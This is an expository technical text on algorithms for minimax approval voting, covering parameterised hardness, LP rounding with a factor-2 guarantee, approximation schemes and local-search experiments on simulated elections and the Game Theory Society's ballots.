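An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for constant k can still be very slow. With 1,000 candidates and ten seats, there are more than 10^23 possible committees, whereas an algorithm that took 2^k · m steps would need only about a million. Parameterised complexity studies this difference. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a parameter r, which is some chosen feature of the input, if an algorithm solves it in time f(r) times a polynomial in the size of the input. The function f may grow very fast, but r must not appear in the exponent of m or n.

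Misra and colleagues prove that computing a minimax committee is W[2]-hard when parameterised by the committee size k. Complexity theorists believe that some problems in W[2] have no FPT algorithm, so a W[2]-hard problem probably has none either.

The reduction from Vertex Cover cannot prove this, because Vertex Cover is tractable in k. As Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recalls, one can pick any uncovered edge, try each of its two endpoints in turn, and finish after at most 2^k attempts. Misra and colleagues instead use Hitting Set, which replaces edges with sets of any size. The task is to find k elements that meet every set. Elements become candidates and sets become ballots. They add dummy candidates, each on only one ballot, until all ballots have the same length l. A voter who approves at least one winner is then within distance k + l − 2 of the committee,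 and any other voter is at distance k + l. Electing a dummy never helps, because any real candidate on the same ballot satisfies that voter too.

The problem is tractable when the number of voters n is small, because an integer program can count the winners from each group of candidates approved by exactly the same voters. The program has up to 2^n variables, so the running time can grow doubly exponentially in n.

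Misra and colleagues also give a randomised algorithm parameterised by n and k together. It randomly gives each candidate one of k colours, and succeeds if the members of some suitable committee all have different colours. About e^k attempts suffice. For each voter, it considers every set of colours that might supply her with an approved winner, giving 2^(nk) combinations in all. For each combination, it looks for one candidate of each colour whom all the voters relying on that colour approve. The Game Theory Society's 161 voters and 12 seats would give 2^1932 combinations, so checking every possible council is far faster.

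The problem is tractable in the number of candidates m, because an algorithm can try all 2^m sets of candidates. Deleting duplicate ballots shrinks a large election to at most 2^m ballots, but Misra and colleagues show that no polynomial-time preprocessing can shrink every election to a size polynomial in m and d, unless a widely believed conjecture about NP fails. The same holds for n and k.

They also consider a variant that addresses the objection that one outlier has too much power. It asks for a committee within distance d of at least s voters and ignores the rest, which makes the problem harder. In the election built from a graph, with one voter per edge, only voters with two approved winners are within distance k − 2 of a committee of size k. For at least k(k − 1)/2 voters to be that close, the k winners must all be joined to one another. Finding such a group, called a clique, is a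 standard example of a problem that is probably not tractable in k, so the variant is probably intractable even when s, d and k are all parameters.

### Searching outwards from one ballot

The remaining parameter is the target distance d. Misra and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast when d is small, however many voters and candidates there are. It relies on any committee that meets the target being within distance d of every ballot.

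Suppose some committee K* of size k is within distance d of every ballot. Take any ballot and turn it into a committee of size k with as few changes as possible. This is a k-completion of the ballot. It is at least as close to the ballot as K* is, so it is within d of the ballot and, by the triangle inequality, within 2d of K*. The search starts there and repeats these steps:

1. If the current committee K is within distance d of every ballot, stop.
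2. Otherwise, pick a voter who is farther than d from K.
3. Try replacing a winner she did not approve with a loser she did approve, and continue from each resulting committee.

At least one of these swaps brings K closer to K*. Both committees have k members and K* is closer to this voter, so K* contains more candidates she approves and fewer she does not. Some approved candidate is therefore in K* but not in K, and some unapproved candidate is in K but not in K*. Exchanging these two reduces the distance between K and K* by 2. The starting distance is at most 2d, so d such swaps are enough to reach K*.

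The right swap is not known in advance, but the search needs to try only a limited number. If the voter's ballot is P, then K* contains at most (d + k − |P|)/2 candidates she did not approve, so any larger set of unapproved winners includes at least one candidate outside K*. Similarly, K* leaves out at most (d + |P| − k)/2 candidates she approves, so any larger set of approved losers includes at least one member of K*. The search therefore needs to consider at most d + 2 candidates across both groups at each step, which gives at most (d/2 + 1)² swaps. Over d steps this makes at most (d/2 + 1)^(2d) paths, which is no more than d^(2d) once d is at least 2.

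In the four-voter election with two seats and d = 3, the search can start from voter 2's ballot, {a, b}. Voter 4, who approves {c, d, e}, is at distance 5 from it. Replacing b with e gives {a, e}, which leaves voter 3 at distance 4, so that path has to continue. Replacing b with c gives {a, c}, which is within distance 3 of every voter, so the search ends. If every path fails, no committee achieves the target, and the next step is to try a larger d.

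Misra and colleagues originally gave the running time as d^d times a polynomial. Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues (2018), in *Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting*, report that Misra and colleagues wrongly assumed the first committee is within d of K*. It may be 2d away, so the search may need d swaps instead of d/2. The corrected time is d^(2d) times a polynomial.

This is useful only when voters largely agree. With d = 3, d^(2d) is 729, even if there are thousands of candidates. The approximation ratios that LeGrand and colleagues report imply that OPT was 14 in the Game Theory Society election, and 14^28 is about 10^32.

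### Is d^(2d) the best possible?

The free-size problem has much faster algorithms when the distance d is small. *An Optimal Algorithm for Binary Closest String* (2026) gives a randomised local search whose running time is 4^d times a polynomial, down from the previous 5^d. With d = 10, 4^d is about a million, compared with 10^20 for d^(2d).

Cygan and colleagues asked whether fixing the committee size makes the problem that much harder. Their answer depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables needs at least 2^(cN) steps in the worst case. They proved that if ETH holds, no algorithm for fixed-size minimax runs in time 2^o(d log d) times a polynomial, where o(d log d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d log d. They called the algorithm of Misra and colleagues "essentially optimal" because the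 d^(2d) in its running time equals 2^(2d log d), with logarithms to base 2.

The proof is a reduction from k × k-Clique. In this problem, a graph has k² vertices arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one vertex from each row so that an edge joins every pair of chosen vertices. There are k^k ways to choose one vertex from each row. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh had proved that, under ETH, no algorithm solves this problem in time 2^o(k log k).

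Cygan and colleagues make each vertex a candidate, add 2k − 2 dummy candidates, and fill k seats. Every ballot has 2k − 2 names, so a voter with no approved winner is at distance 3k − 2. The target is 3k − 3, which means that every voter needs at least one approved winner. There are two types of ballot:

- A row ballot lists all k vertices of one row and k − 2 dummies, with a separate ballot for every choice of dummies. If a committee had no winner from some row, at least k − 2 dummies would also be losers, and the ballot with that row and those dummies would have no approved winner. Each row must therefore supply a winner, and with k seats it supplies exactly one.
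- For every two vertices in different rows that no edge joins, a ballot lists everyone else in those two rows. If both vertices won, this voter would have no approved winner.

A committee therefore meets the target exactly when it is a solution to k × k-Clique. The number of ballots is only exponential in k, which is much smaller than k^k. Since d is 3k − 3, a 2^o(d log d) algorithm for minimax would give a 2^o(k log k) algorithm for k × k-Clique and so refute ETH.

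### After the refutation of ETH

ETH turned out to be false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another a day later in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2^O(N log log N / √log N). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than N, which is enough to refute ETH. SETH, the stronger hypothesis that the time to solve satisfiability approaches 2^N as clauses get longer, is also false.

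The claim that d^(2d) is essentially optimal has therefore lost its support. The algorithm still works, and minimax is still NP-hard, because neither result relied on ETH. The reduction from k × k-Clique is also still valid, but its conclusion now needs a different assumption.

Fortnow stresses that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Cygan and colleagues described breaking their bound as "equivalent to disproving ETH", but they proved only that a faster minimax algorithm would refute ETH, so the refutation does not supply such an algorithm. The new method also does not extend to all problems in NP. Fortnow gives Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman as examples where translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. The obvious translation of minimax has the same drawback because it needs extra variables to count each voter's disagreements. With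 m candidates and n voters, it uses on the order of nm variables, and trying all 2^m committees is usually faster.

The new algorithm has no practical effect even for 3-SAT, because no computer could store an input large enough for it to do better than exhaustive search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated from the parameters in the algorithm's paper that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

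Researchers are now looking for other assumptions to support the lower bounds that relied on ETH. Molter surveys those that follow from the weaker assumption that FPT and W[1] are different, and proves seven more for graph problems and set systems. For minimax, the simplest fix would be to assume that k × k-Clique has no 2^o(k log k)-time algorithm, which would restore the bound of Cygan and colleagues. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a work that proposes a "k × k Clique Hypothesis". There is less evidence for such an assumption than there once was for ETH, because the hardness of k × k-Clique was itself derived from ETH.

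Two lower bounds specific to the free-size problem also no longer hold. Abboud and colleagues had shown that, under SETH, no algorithm reduces the 2^m steps of exhaustive search to 2^((1−ε)m) for any fixed ε > 0. The 4^d algorithm was likewise optimal only under SETH. These arguments no longer rule out faster algorithms for either version.

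## Rounding a linear program to stay within twice the optimum

Minimax is hard to compute because a committee must either include a candidate or leave her out. Caragiannis and colleagues' algorithm first drops this restriction and finds the best "fractional" committee, in which a candidate may hold, for example, half a seat. It then rounds the fractions to get a real committee of k members. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and no voter is farther than 2·OPT from the committee it returns. The best earlier guarantee, from LeGrand and colleagues, was 3·OPT.

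### The integer program

The algorithm starts from an exact description of the fixed-size problem. Each candidate a has a variable x_a, and one further variable, q, stands for the greatest distance. The task is to minimise q subject to these conditions:

- For every voter i, q + 2·(sum of x_a over the candidates in P_i) ≥ k + |P_i|.
- The x_a of all candidates add up to k.
- Each x_a is 0 or 1.
- q ≥ 0.

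Candidate a wins if x_a = 1, so the second condition requires exactly k winners. The sum in the first condition counts the winners whom voter i approves. Moving it to the right-hand side gives q ≥ k + |P_i| − 2|P_i ∩ K|, so q must be at least every voter's distance from the committee K. For a given committee, the smallest such q is the greatest of these distances, so minimising q over all committees gives OPT.

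This is an integer program, which general-purpose solvers can often handle at moderate sizes. The Python library abcvoting, for example, can find exact winning committees by passing minimax elections to solvers such as Gurobi and HiGHS.

The approximation algorithm changes only the third condition, letting each x_a take any value from 0 to 1. The result is a linear program, which an interior-point method can solve in polynomial time, as Cygan and colleagues note. Because the x_a still add up to k, voter i's distance, k + |P_i| − 2·(sum of x_a over P_i), equals the sum of 1 − x_a over the candidates she approves plus the sum of x_a over those she does not. If she approves a candidate with x_a = 0.7, that candidate adds 0.3 to her distance.

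Let q* be the smallest q that the linear program allows. The optimal committee also meets the relaxed conditions, so q* is at most OPT. The algorithm solves the linear program and elects the k candidates with the largest x_a, breaking ties arbitrarily.

### A worked example

In the four-voter election from the first section, the ballots are {a, b, e}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, there are two seats, and OPT is 3. The linear program has these four voter conditions:

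- q + 2(x_a + x_b + x_e) ≥ 5
- q + 2(x_a + x_b) ≥ 4
- q + 2(x_a + x_b + x_c + x_d) ≥ 6
- q + 2(x_c + x_d + x_e) ≥ 5

Each candidate appears in exactly two of the first, third and fourth conditions, and the x values add up to 2, so adding these three conditions gives 3q + 8 ≥ 16, or q ≥ 8/3. The program reaches this bound when x_a + x_b = 5/6, x_c + x_d = 5/6 and x_e = 1/3. Voters 1, 3 and 4 are then at fractional distance 8/3, and voter 2 is at 7/3.

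Distances from real committees are whole numbers, so q* = 8/3 also implies that OPT is at least 3. The committee {a, c} has a maximum distance of 3, so it is optimal, and there is no need to check the other nine pairs.

The solution fixes only the sums x_a + x_b and x_c + x_d, so the committee depends on how the solver divides them:

| Division | x_a | x_b | x_c | x_d | x_e | Elected | Maximum distance |
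|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/3 | {a, c} | 3 |
| Even | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/3 | {a, b}, if ties go alphabetically | 5 |

The simplex method, which moves between corners of the feasible set, ends at an uneven division like the one in the first row and finds a minimax committee. An interior-point method tends towards the middle of the set of optimal solutions, as in the second row. Four candidates then tie for two seats, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects the minisum committee {a, b}, which is within the guarantee but much worse than the best committee.

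### Why no distance more than doubles

Rounding at most doubles each voter's fractional distance. No fractional distance exceeds q*, and q* is at most OPT, so every voter is within 2·OPT of the committee.

For any voter with ballot P, let p be the number of candidates on the ballot, y the number of them on the elected committee K, and s the sum of x_a over the ballot. Her distance from K is D = k + p − 2y, and her fractional distance is k + p − 2s.

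The proof uses the order in which the algorithm fills the seats. Let t be the smallest x_a of any winner. Every loser then has an x_a of at most t, which gives two inequalities:

1. The voter approves y winners, each with an x_a of at most 1, and p − y losers, each with an x_a of at most t. Therefore s ≤ y + (p − y)t.
2. She does not approve the other k − y winners, each of whom has an x_a of at least t. The candidates outside her ballot have a total of k − s, so k − s ≥ (k − y)t.

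Multiplying the first inequality by k − y and the second by p − y makes the terms containing t equal. Eliminating them leaves

s·D ≤ kp − y².

Now suppose that her distance more than doubled, so that D > 2(k + p − 2s). Since D = k + p − 2y, this rearranges to 4s > k + p + 2y. Multiplying both sides by D gives

4s·D > (k + p + 2y)(k + p − 2y) = (k + p)² − 4y².

But the earlier inequality shows that 4s·D is at most 4kp − 4y². Together, the two inequalities imply 4kp > (k + p)², which simplifies to 0 > (k − p)². No square is negative, so the distance cannot have more than doubled.

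Caragiannis and colleagues apply this argument to the voter farthest from the committee, which is enough to prove the ratio of 2, but it works for every voter. The same algebra shows that the distance can exactly double only if the ballot has k names. For any other ballot with D above 0, D + (k − p)²/D is at most twice the fractional distance. In the example, voter 4 approves three candidates for two seats and ends up at distance 5, so this sum is 5.2, just below the limit of 16/3.

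The algorithm can reach a ratio of 2. Suppose two voters cast {a, b} and {c, d} to fill two seats. Setting every x_a to 1/2 is an optimal fractional solution with q* = 2, and the committee {a, c} also has a maximum distance of 2. If the solver returns this fractional solution and the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, it elects {a, b}, which is at distance 4 from the second voter.

### The integrality gap

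A better rounding method would avoid that mistake, for instance by taking one candidate from each ballot. In other elections, the fractional optimum is only half of OPT, so any committee produced by rounding has a maximum distance to the ballots of at least twice the fractional optimum.

The smallest example has one seat and two voters, with ballots {a} and {b}. The conditions are q + 2x_a ≥ 2 and q + 2x_b ≥ 2. If each candidate gets half the seat, both voters are at fractional distance 1. Adding the two conditions gives 2q + 2 ≥ 4, so q* = 1. Any actual committee has only one of the candidates and is at distance 2 from the other's supporter, so OPT = 2.

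The largest possible value of OPT/q* is called the integrality gap of the program. The example shows that it is at least 2, and the proof above shows that it is at most 2. Caragiannis and colleagues construct an election with a gap of 2 for every committee size k:

- Take 2k candidates, and let one voter approve each possible set of k of them.
- Any committee of size k leaves out k candidates. One voter approves exactly those k, so she has no approved winner and is at distance 2k. OPT is therefore 2k.
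- If every candidate gets x_a = 1/2, each ballot has a sum of k/2. Every voter is then at fractional distance 2k − k = k.

This takes six voters with two seats and about 2.7 million with 12. Sornat (2019) explains the gap geometrically in *Approximation Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and Clustering Problems*. The ballots come in pairs of exact opposites, and the vector of halves lies midway between the two ballots of every pair, which no real committee can do.

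Because of this gap, comparing a committee's maximum distance with q* cannot prove a ratio below 2. If a rounding method always kept the maximum distance within 1.9·q*, it would have to find a committee with a maximum distance of at most 1.9 in the election with ballots {a} and {b}, and there is none. The method can still elect an optimal committee in such elections. In the 2k-candidate election it always does, because every committee has a maximum distance of 2k. But q* underestimates OPT there, so a better guarantee needs more information than this linear program supplies. Byrka and Sornat (2014), in *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting*, obtained a ratio of 1 + ε by also using the ballots of small groups of voters.

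### A voter can still gain by lying

LeGrand and colleagues proved that every exact fixed-size minimax rule is manipulable, but their theorem does not cover this algorithm, which sometimes elects a committee that is not minimax. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that the three-voter election from the second section settles whether the algorithm is manipulable. That election has two seats and the ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}.

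If everyone is honest, the linear program has only one optimal solution. Voter 3's condition is q + 2x_b ≥ 3, so q is at least 1, and it can equal 1 only if x_b = 1. Candidates a and c then share the other seat. Voter 1's distance is 2x_c and voter 2's is 2x_a, so keeping both within 1 requires x_a = x_c = 1/2. The algorithm elects b, and a and c tie for the second seat.

Suppose the tie goes to a. The committee is {a, b}, and voter 2 is at distance 2 from it. If she reports {c} instead of {b, c}, her condition becomes q + 2x_c ≥ 3, while voter 1's still requires q ≥ 2x_c. Together they give 2q ≥ 3, so q is at least 3/2. The program reaches this value only with these x_a:

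| | x_a | x_b | x_c | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 2 reports {b, c} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | b, and a or c |
| Voter 2 reports {c} | 1/4 to 1/2 | 3/4 to 1 | 3/4 | {b, c} |

Voter 2's false, shorter ballot makes the program give c a larger value. Candidates b and c then have the two largest values in every optimal solution, so the outcome doesn't depend on the choice of solver. Voter 2 gets exactly the two candidates on her true ballot.

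If the tie goes to c, voter 1 can gain in the same way by reporting {a}. If a fair coin breaks the tie, voter 2's expected distance is 1 if she is honest and 0 if she lies.

The algorithm's speed also helps manipulators. A voter who knows the other ballots can test any false ballot by solving one linear program instead of an NP-hard problem.

### Averaging the c largest distances

The same rounding works for some of the OWA rules between minimax and minisum. Amanatidis and colleagues apply it to the rule that minimises the average of the c largest distances. In the linear program, they require q to be at least the average fractional distance of every group of c voters, then again elect the k candidates with the largest x_a.

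The ratio is again at most 2. Rounding at most doubles each voter's distance, so the c voters farthest from the rounded committee have an average distance of at most twice their fractional average. That fractional average is at most q*, and q* is at most the best average any actual committee can achieve.

The linear program has a condition for each group of c voters, which would mean about 10^47 conditions for the Game Theory Society's 161 voters with c = 80. Amanatidis and colleagues avoid listing them all. Given a proposed solution, their method computes every voter's fractional distance and checks only the c largest. If the average of those is at most q, every group meets its condition. If not, the condition for those c voters is violated. Linear programming methods that use such checks can finish in polynomial time despite the number of conditions.

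A shorter formulation removes the need for these checks. Ponce, Puerto and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Programming formulations for the efficient solution of the k-sum approval voting*, write the sum of the c largest distances as the smallest value, over all thresholds t ≥ 0, of

c·t + (the total amount by which distances exceed t).

The minimum occurs when t is the c-th largest distance. This needs only t and one extra variable per voter. They kept the requirement that each x_a be 0 or 1 and looked for exact solutions. In tests on random elections with up to 200 voters and 60 candidates, their programs quickly found the optimum every time.

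When the committee can be any size, a simpler rounding rule elects every candidate with an x_a of at least 1/2. If the result for a candidate differs from a voter's ballot, that candidate contributed at least 1/2 to her fractional distance and now contributes 1, so her total distance at most doubles. This rule can't guarantee a committee of fixed size. In the four-voter example, the even division gives every candidate less than 1/2, so the rule would leave both seats empty.

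Amanatidis and colleagues also show that these programs have integrality gaps of at least 2 − 2/k for fixed size and 2 − 2/m for free size. So when k or m is large, we cannot prove a ratio much below 2 by comparing a committee with the fractional optimum.

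## Approximation schemes and local search

Byrka and Sornat improved on the linear program's limit of 2 by also using the ballots of small groups of voters. Their method is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), which means that for every fixed ε > 0 it gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a committee whose maximum distance is at most (1 + ε)·OPT.

In 1999, Li, Ma and Wang found a PTAS for Closest String, the free-size version of the problem. The obvious way to adapt it to k seats is to add or drop candidates from its output until k remain. LeGrand and colleagues show that this guarantees a ratio of 3 + ε, and a ratio of 3 can occur. Suppose there is one seat and two voters cast {a, b} and {a, c}. Without a size limit, {a} and {a, b, c} are both within distance 1 of each ballot. If the scheme returns {a, b, c} and the trimming keeps only b, the second voter is at distance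 3, whereas electing a would have left both voters at distance 1.

### Starting from a few ballots

Byrka and Sornat build the committee size into the search. Their algorithm goes through every group of R voters, where R depends only on ε, and does the following for each group:

1. Mark the candidates on whom all R ballots agree. Candidates on every ballot are provisional winners, candidates on none are provisional losers, and the rest are undecided.
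2. Try every way of dividing the k seats between the agreed candidates and the undecided ones.
3. If there are too many or too few provisional winners for their share of the seats, drop or add as few as possible.
4. Fill the other seats with undecided candidates, keeping the maximum distance over all n voters as small as possible.

The algorithm then elects the best committee it has found.

In the four-voter election from the first section, with two seats, voters 3 and 4 cast the ballots {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}. They agree only on c and d, whom both approve, so a, b and e are undecided.

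| Seats for c and d | Best committee | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {c, d} | 5 |
| 1 | {a, c} | 3 |
| 0 | {a, e} | 4 |

Electing both c and d would be a mistake, but the algorithm also tries electing only one of them, which leads to a minimax committee.

Byrka and Sornat took the small groups and the treatment of undecided positions from Li, Ma and Wang. They added the division of seats and the correction in step 3, which Closest String does not need because its solution may contain any number of ones.

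### Why some group is good enough

Let K* be an optimal committee. Call an agreed candidate an error if the group's shared vote on her differs from K*. A single ballot has at most OPT errors, since its distance from K* is at most OPT. Adding a ballot to the group never creates a new agreed candidate, so it never adds an error.

The group starts with one ballot, and each step adds the ballot that removes the most errors. The first R additions remove at most OPT errors in total, so at least one of them removes at most OPT/R. Just before that addition, no ballot could have removed more than OPT/R errors. Byrka and Sornat prove that the group keeps this property if it grows to exactly R ballots.

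A new ballot removes an error when its voter agrees with K* rather than the group. In a group with this property, every voter therefore agrees with K* on at most OPT/R of the errors. If the committee matches the group on the agreed candidates and K* on the undecided ones, each voter's distance from it is at most OPT/R more than their distance from K*.

That committee may have the wrong size. Suppose K* contains more of the agreed candidates than the group does, so step 3 adds some. Because the corrected committee has as many members as K*, a voter's distance rises relative to K* by 2 for each approved winner she loses on net. Every candidate in K* but not in the corrected committee is an error, and the voter approves at most OPT/R of these, so her distance rises by at most 2·OPT/R. A similar argument covers the case where step 3 drops candidates.

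Identifying a good group requires K*, which is unknown, so the algorithm tries every group. This takes polynomial time because R is fixed.

Step 4 is an easier minimax problem than the original. A candidate is undecided only if at least one of the R ballots disagrees with K* about her, so there are at most R·OPT undecided candidates. If their number is at most a constant times log n, the algorithm can try every subset. If only a few seats remain for them, it can try every way of filling those seats.

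In all other cases, the algorithm solves a linear program for the undecided candidates and treats the solution as probabilities. A candidate with x_a = 0.7 wins with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Each voter's expected distance then equals her distance from the fractional solution. OPT is large because there are many undecided candidates, and standard bounds on sums of independent variables show that no voter is likely to be much farther from the outcome than expected. The number of winners may be slightly off, so the algorithm corrects it again. Byrka and Sornat note that a deterministic procedure can replace the random draws.

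### A faster scheme

Cygan and colleagues found a faster scheme that treats elections with a large OPT differently from those with a small one and does not go through groups of ballots.

If OPT is at least 122·ln n/ε², the algorithm can use a single linear program for the whole election. It elects each candidate a with probability x_a, then adds or drops candidates to reach k. With probability at least 1/2, the resulting committee is within distance (1 + ε)·OPT of every voter, and repeated runs can make failure as unlikely as desired. This is consistent with the integrality gap of 2 because the elections that show the gap have one voter for each set of k among 2k candidates. In these elections, ln n grows in proportion to k, and OPT, which is 2k, is always below the threshold.

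If OPT is smaller, the scheme uses a randomised version of Misra and colleagues' search. Given a target d, the search starts from a k-completion of some ballot. While any voter is farther than (1 + ε)d from the committee, it picks such a voter and replaces a random winner she did not approve with a random loser she did.

Random choices work because a voter that far away leaves many correct ones. Suppose some committee K* is within d of every ballot. The voter is more than εd closer to K* than to the current committee, and each additional approved winner brings her 2 closer. K* must therefore contain at least εd/2 of the losers she approves and leave out at least εd/2 of the winners she does not. As long as the search has made only correct swaps, she disagrees with the current committee on at most 3d candidates. A random swap is then correct with probability at least

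(εd/2)² / (3d/2)² = (ε/3)².

At most d correct swaps lead to K*, so one run succeeds with probability at least (ε/3)^(2d). If a suitable committee exists, repeating the run (3/ε)^(2d) times succeeds with probability greater than one half. The running time is (3/ε)^(2d) times a polynomial, compared with d^(2d) for the exact search, so approximation is faster when ε is greater than 3/d. Cygan and colleagues showed that this was close to the best possible under ETH, which has since fallen.

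Combining the two cases gives a PTAS that runs in n^O(log(1/ε)/ε²) time, multiplied by a polynomial in m. In Byrka and Sornat's scheme, the exponents of both n and m can grow like 1/ε⁴. The new scheme is nearly as fast as Ma and Sun's n^O(1/ε²) scheme for Closest String, so fixing the committee size adds little to the running time. But the new scheme relies on random choices, and Cygan and colleagues see no direct way to remove them.

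Neither scheme is practical. Byrka and Sornat's proof uses groups of 12 ballots to guarantee a ratio of 1.5. The Game Theory Society's 161 ballots form about 4 × 10^17 such groups, far more than the 2.7 million possible councils. With 161 voters, the newer scheme's linear program is guaranteed to work only if OPT is about 620 or more, even with ε close to 1, but no voter can disagree with a council on more than 24 candidates. Cygan and colleagues acknowledge that the large constants are a problem, but hope further engineering could make their ideas useful.

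Randomness is also awkward in an election, because two correct counts of the same ballots may elect different committees. Cygan and colleagues concede that this could be controversial in political elections, and suggest that randomised methods suit frequent decisions such as online scheduling better. Byrka and Sornat note that their scheme cannot be strategyproof, because there is a lower bound on the approximation ratio of strategyproof rules.

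### Limits on efficient schemes

With a running time such as n^(1/ε²), the exponent grows as accuracy improves, reaching 100 at ε = 0.1. An efficient scheme (EPTAS) would run in time f(ε) times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on ε.

Cygan, Lokshtanov and colleagues (2015) proved in *Lower bounds for approximation schemes for Closest String* that an efficient scheme for Closest String would imply FPT = W[1], which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Their theorem covers binary strings, so it applies directly to free-size committees. It also applies to fixed-size committees, because running an efficient fixed-size scheme for every k from 0 to m and keeping the best committee would give an efficient scheme for the free-size problem.

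The usual way to rule out an efficient approximation scheme is to show that the problem is intractable when parameterised by d. Distances are whole numbers, so any scheme becomes exact once ε is below 1/d, and an efficient scheme would therefore make the problem tractable in d. This argument does not work for Closest String, which the 4^d algorithm shows is tractable in d.

The 2015 proof starts instead from the problem of finding r vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, which is W[1]-hard in r. It translates the graph into ballots with a target distance d that may be large even when r is small. If the r vertices exist, some committee is within d of every ballot; otherwise, every committee is farther than (1 + 1/(cr))·d from some ballot, where c is a constant. An efficient scheme with ε = 1/(cr) could distinguish these cases, which would make the graph problem tractable in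 r.

To create this gap, the proof represents each vertex by a string whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the number of vertices. The strings for any two vertices differ in about half their positions. A committee consists mainly of r blocks, each of which should be close to one chosen vertex's string. A block that matches no vertex is wrong in a fixed share of its positions, or roughly 1/r of the whole committee string.

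A companion theorem ruled out schemes with running time f(ε)·n^o(1/ε), but it assumed ETH and has been unsupported since ETH was refuted. The result about efficient schemes does not assume ETH, so it still holds. Schemes with running times between n^O(1/ε) and n^O(1/ε²) were an open possibility even before ETH was refuted.

### Local search

For elections of ordinary size, LeGrand and colleagues proposed a much simpler method, though it does not guarantee an approximation ratio close to 1. It starts with any committee of size k and checks every committee that can be formed by replacing up to p members, where p is 1 or 2. It moves to the one with the smallest maximum distance, choosing at random if several tie, and stops once the maximum has stayed the same for m rounds. The running time is at most proportional to n·m^(2p+3). With 24 candidates and 12 seats, each round compares the current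 committee with 144 others if p = 1 and with 4,500 if p = 2.

Moving between tied committees can help local search reach a better one. *Fixed-size Minimax for Committee Elections*, a set of slides by LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta (2006), shows this on the six-voter election from the second section, with voter 1's false ballot. The search starts at {b, e}, which has a maximum distance of 4, and no single replacement lowers it. The search moves to {b, d}, also at 4, and then replaces b with c to reach the minimax committee {c, d}, at 3.

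They tried four starting points:

- the minisum committee
- a k-completion of a ballot, chosen to keep the sum of distances low
- a random committee
- a k-completion of the ballot whose greatest distance from any other ballot is largest

For the tests, they generated 5,000 elections in each of six settings. In four settings, every voter approved each candidate with probability 1/2. In the other two, 40 per cent of voters shared one randomly drawn set of approval probabilities, another 40 per cent shared a second set, and the rest approved each candidate with probability 1/2. They also ran each search 5,000 times on the Game Theory Society's 2003 ballots.

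The table gives the average ratio, then the worst. Both local searches in the table start from the minisum committee, and the k-completions are built from randomly chosen ballots.

| Voters, candidates, seats | Swapping one | Swapping up to two | Minisum | k-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 10 (coin flips) | 1.006 / 1.182 | 1.000 / 1.091 | 1.165 / 1.546 | 1.248 / 1.667 |
| 200, 20, 10 (coin flips) | 1.032 / 1.077 | 1.013 / 1.077 | 1.152 / 1.462 | 1.187 / 1.462 |
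| 800, 20, 10 (coin flips) | 1.001 / 1.071 | 1.001 / 1.071 | 1.106 / 1.357 | 1.120 / 1.357 |
| 50, 24, 12 (coin flips) | 1.009 / 1.154 | 1.001 / 1.077 | 1.167 / 1.692 | 1.257 / 1.615 |
| 50, 20, 10 (two groups) | 1.008 / 1.200 | 1.000 / 1.100 | 1.212 / 1.636 | 1.312 / 1.818 |
| 200, 20, 10 (two groups) | 1.021 / 1.091 | 1.003 / 1.083 | 1.193 / 1.583 | 1.242 / 1.583 |
| 161, 24, 12 (Game Theory Society) | 1.001 / 1.071 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.214 / 1.214 | 1.357 / 1.357 |

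The four starting points gave similar results overall. Minisum was sometimes significantly better than the others, and never significantly worse.

A search can narrowly miss the optimum in many elections and still have an average ratio close to 1. In the second row, the highest ratio is 1.077, or 14/13, so the search never missed the optimum by more than 1. Its average of 1.032 with one-member swaps therefore means that it missed the optimum in at least 41 per cent of the elections. With swaps of up to two members, it missed in at least 16 per cent.

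### The Game Theory Society's ballots

The slides give the optimum for the real ballots as 14, so the minisum ratio of 1.2143 is 17/14. At least one member disagreed with the elected council about 17 of the 24 candidates, while no member would have disagreed with a minimax council about more than 14. Even 14 is a large distance, since drawing the 12 seats by lot would have given every voter an expected distance of exactly 12, whatever her ballot.

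Searches that swapped up to two members found a council at distance 14 in every run, from all four starting points. Searches that swapped only one member sometimes stopped at 15. The averages imply that this happened in about 2 per cent of runs from the minisum council and about 8 per cent from a random one. The k-completion ratio corresponds to a distance of 19. Its average and worst values are the same, which suggests that it comes from a single council rather than 5,000 random choices.

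These ratios make every method look good, because even the worst possible committee could not have done very badly. LeGrand and colleagues also calculated that committee's ratio for each election. Its average was between 1.33 and 1.85 in each of the six simulated settings, and it never exceeded 2.22. With hundreds of random ballots, OPT is well above half the number of candidates, so no committee can have a ratio near 3.

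An earlier version of the study, by LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, in *Approval Voting*, allows for this by rescaling the results so that the optimum scores 100 per cent and the worst possible committee scores 0. In the simulations, minisum averaged 69 to 77 per cent and the k-completions 62 to 65 per cent. Local search was still clearly better on this stricter measure, averaging at least 93 per cent with one-member swaps and nearly 97 per cent or more with two. On the real ballots, the worst council is at distance 24, so minisum scores (24 − 17)/(24 − 14), or 70 per cent.

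### How local search can fail

Performance on random elections is weak evidence about the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues announced a lower bound "very close to 3" on the approximation ratio of a broad class of local searches, including those that LeGrand and colleagues tested, but left the details to a final version of their paper.

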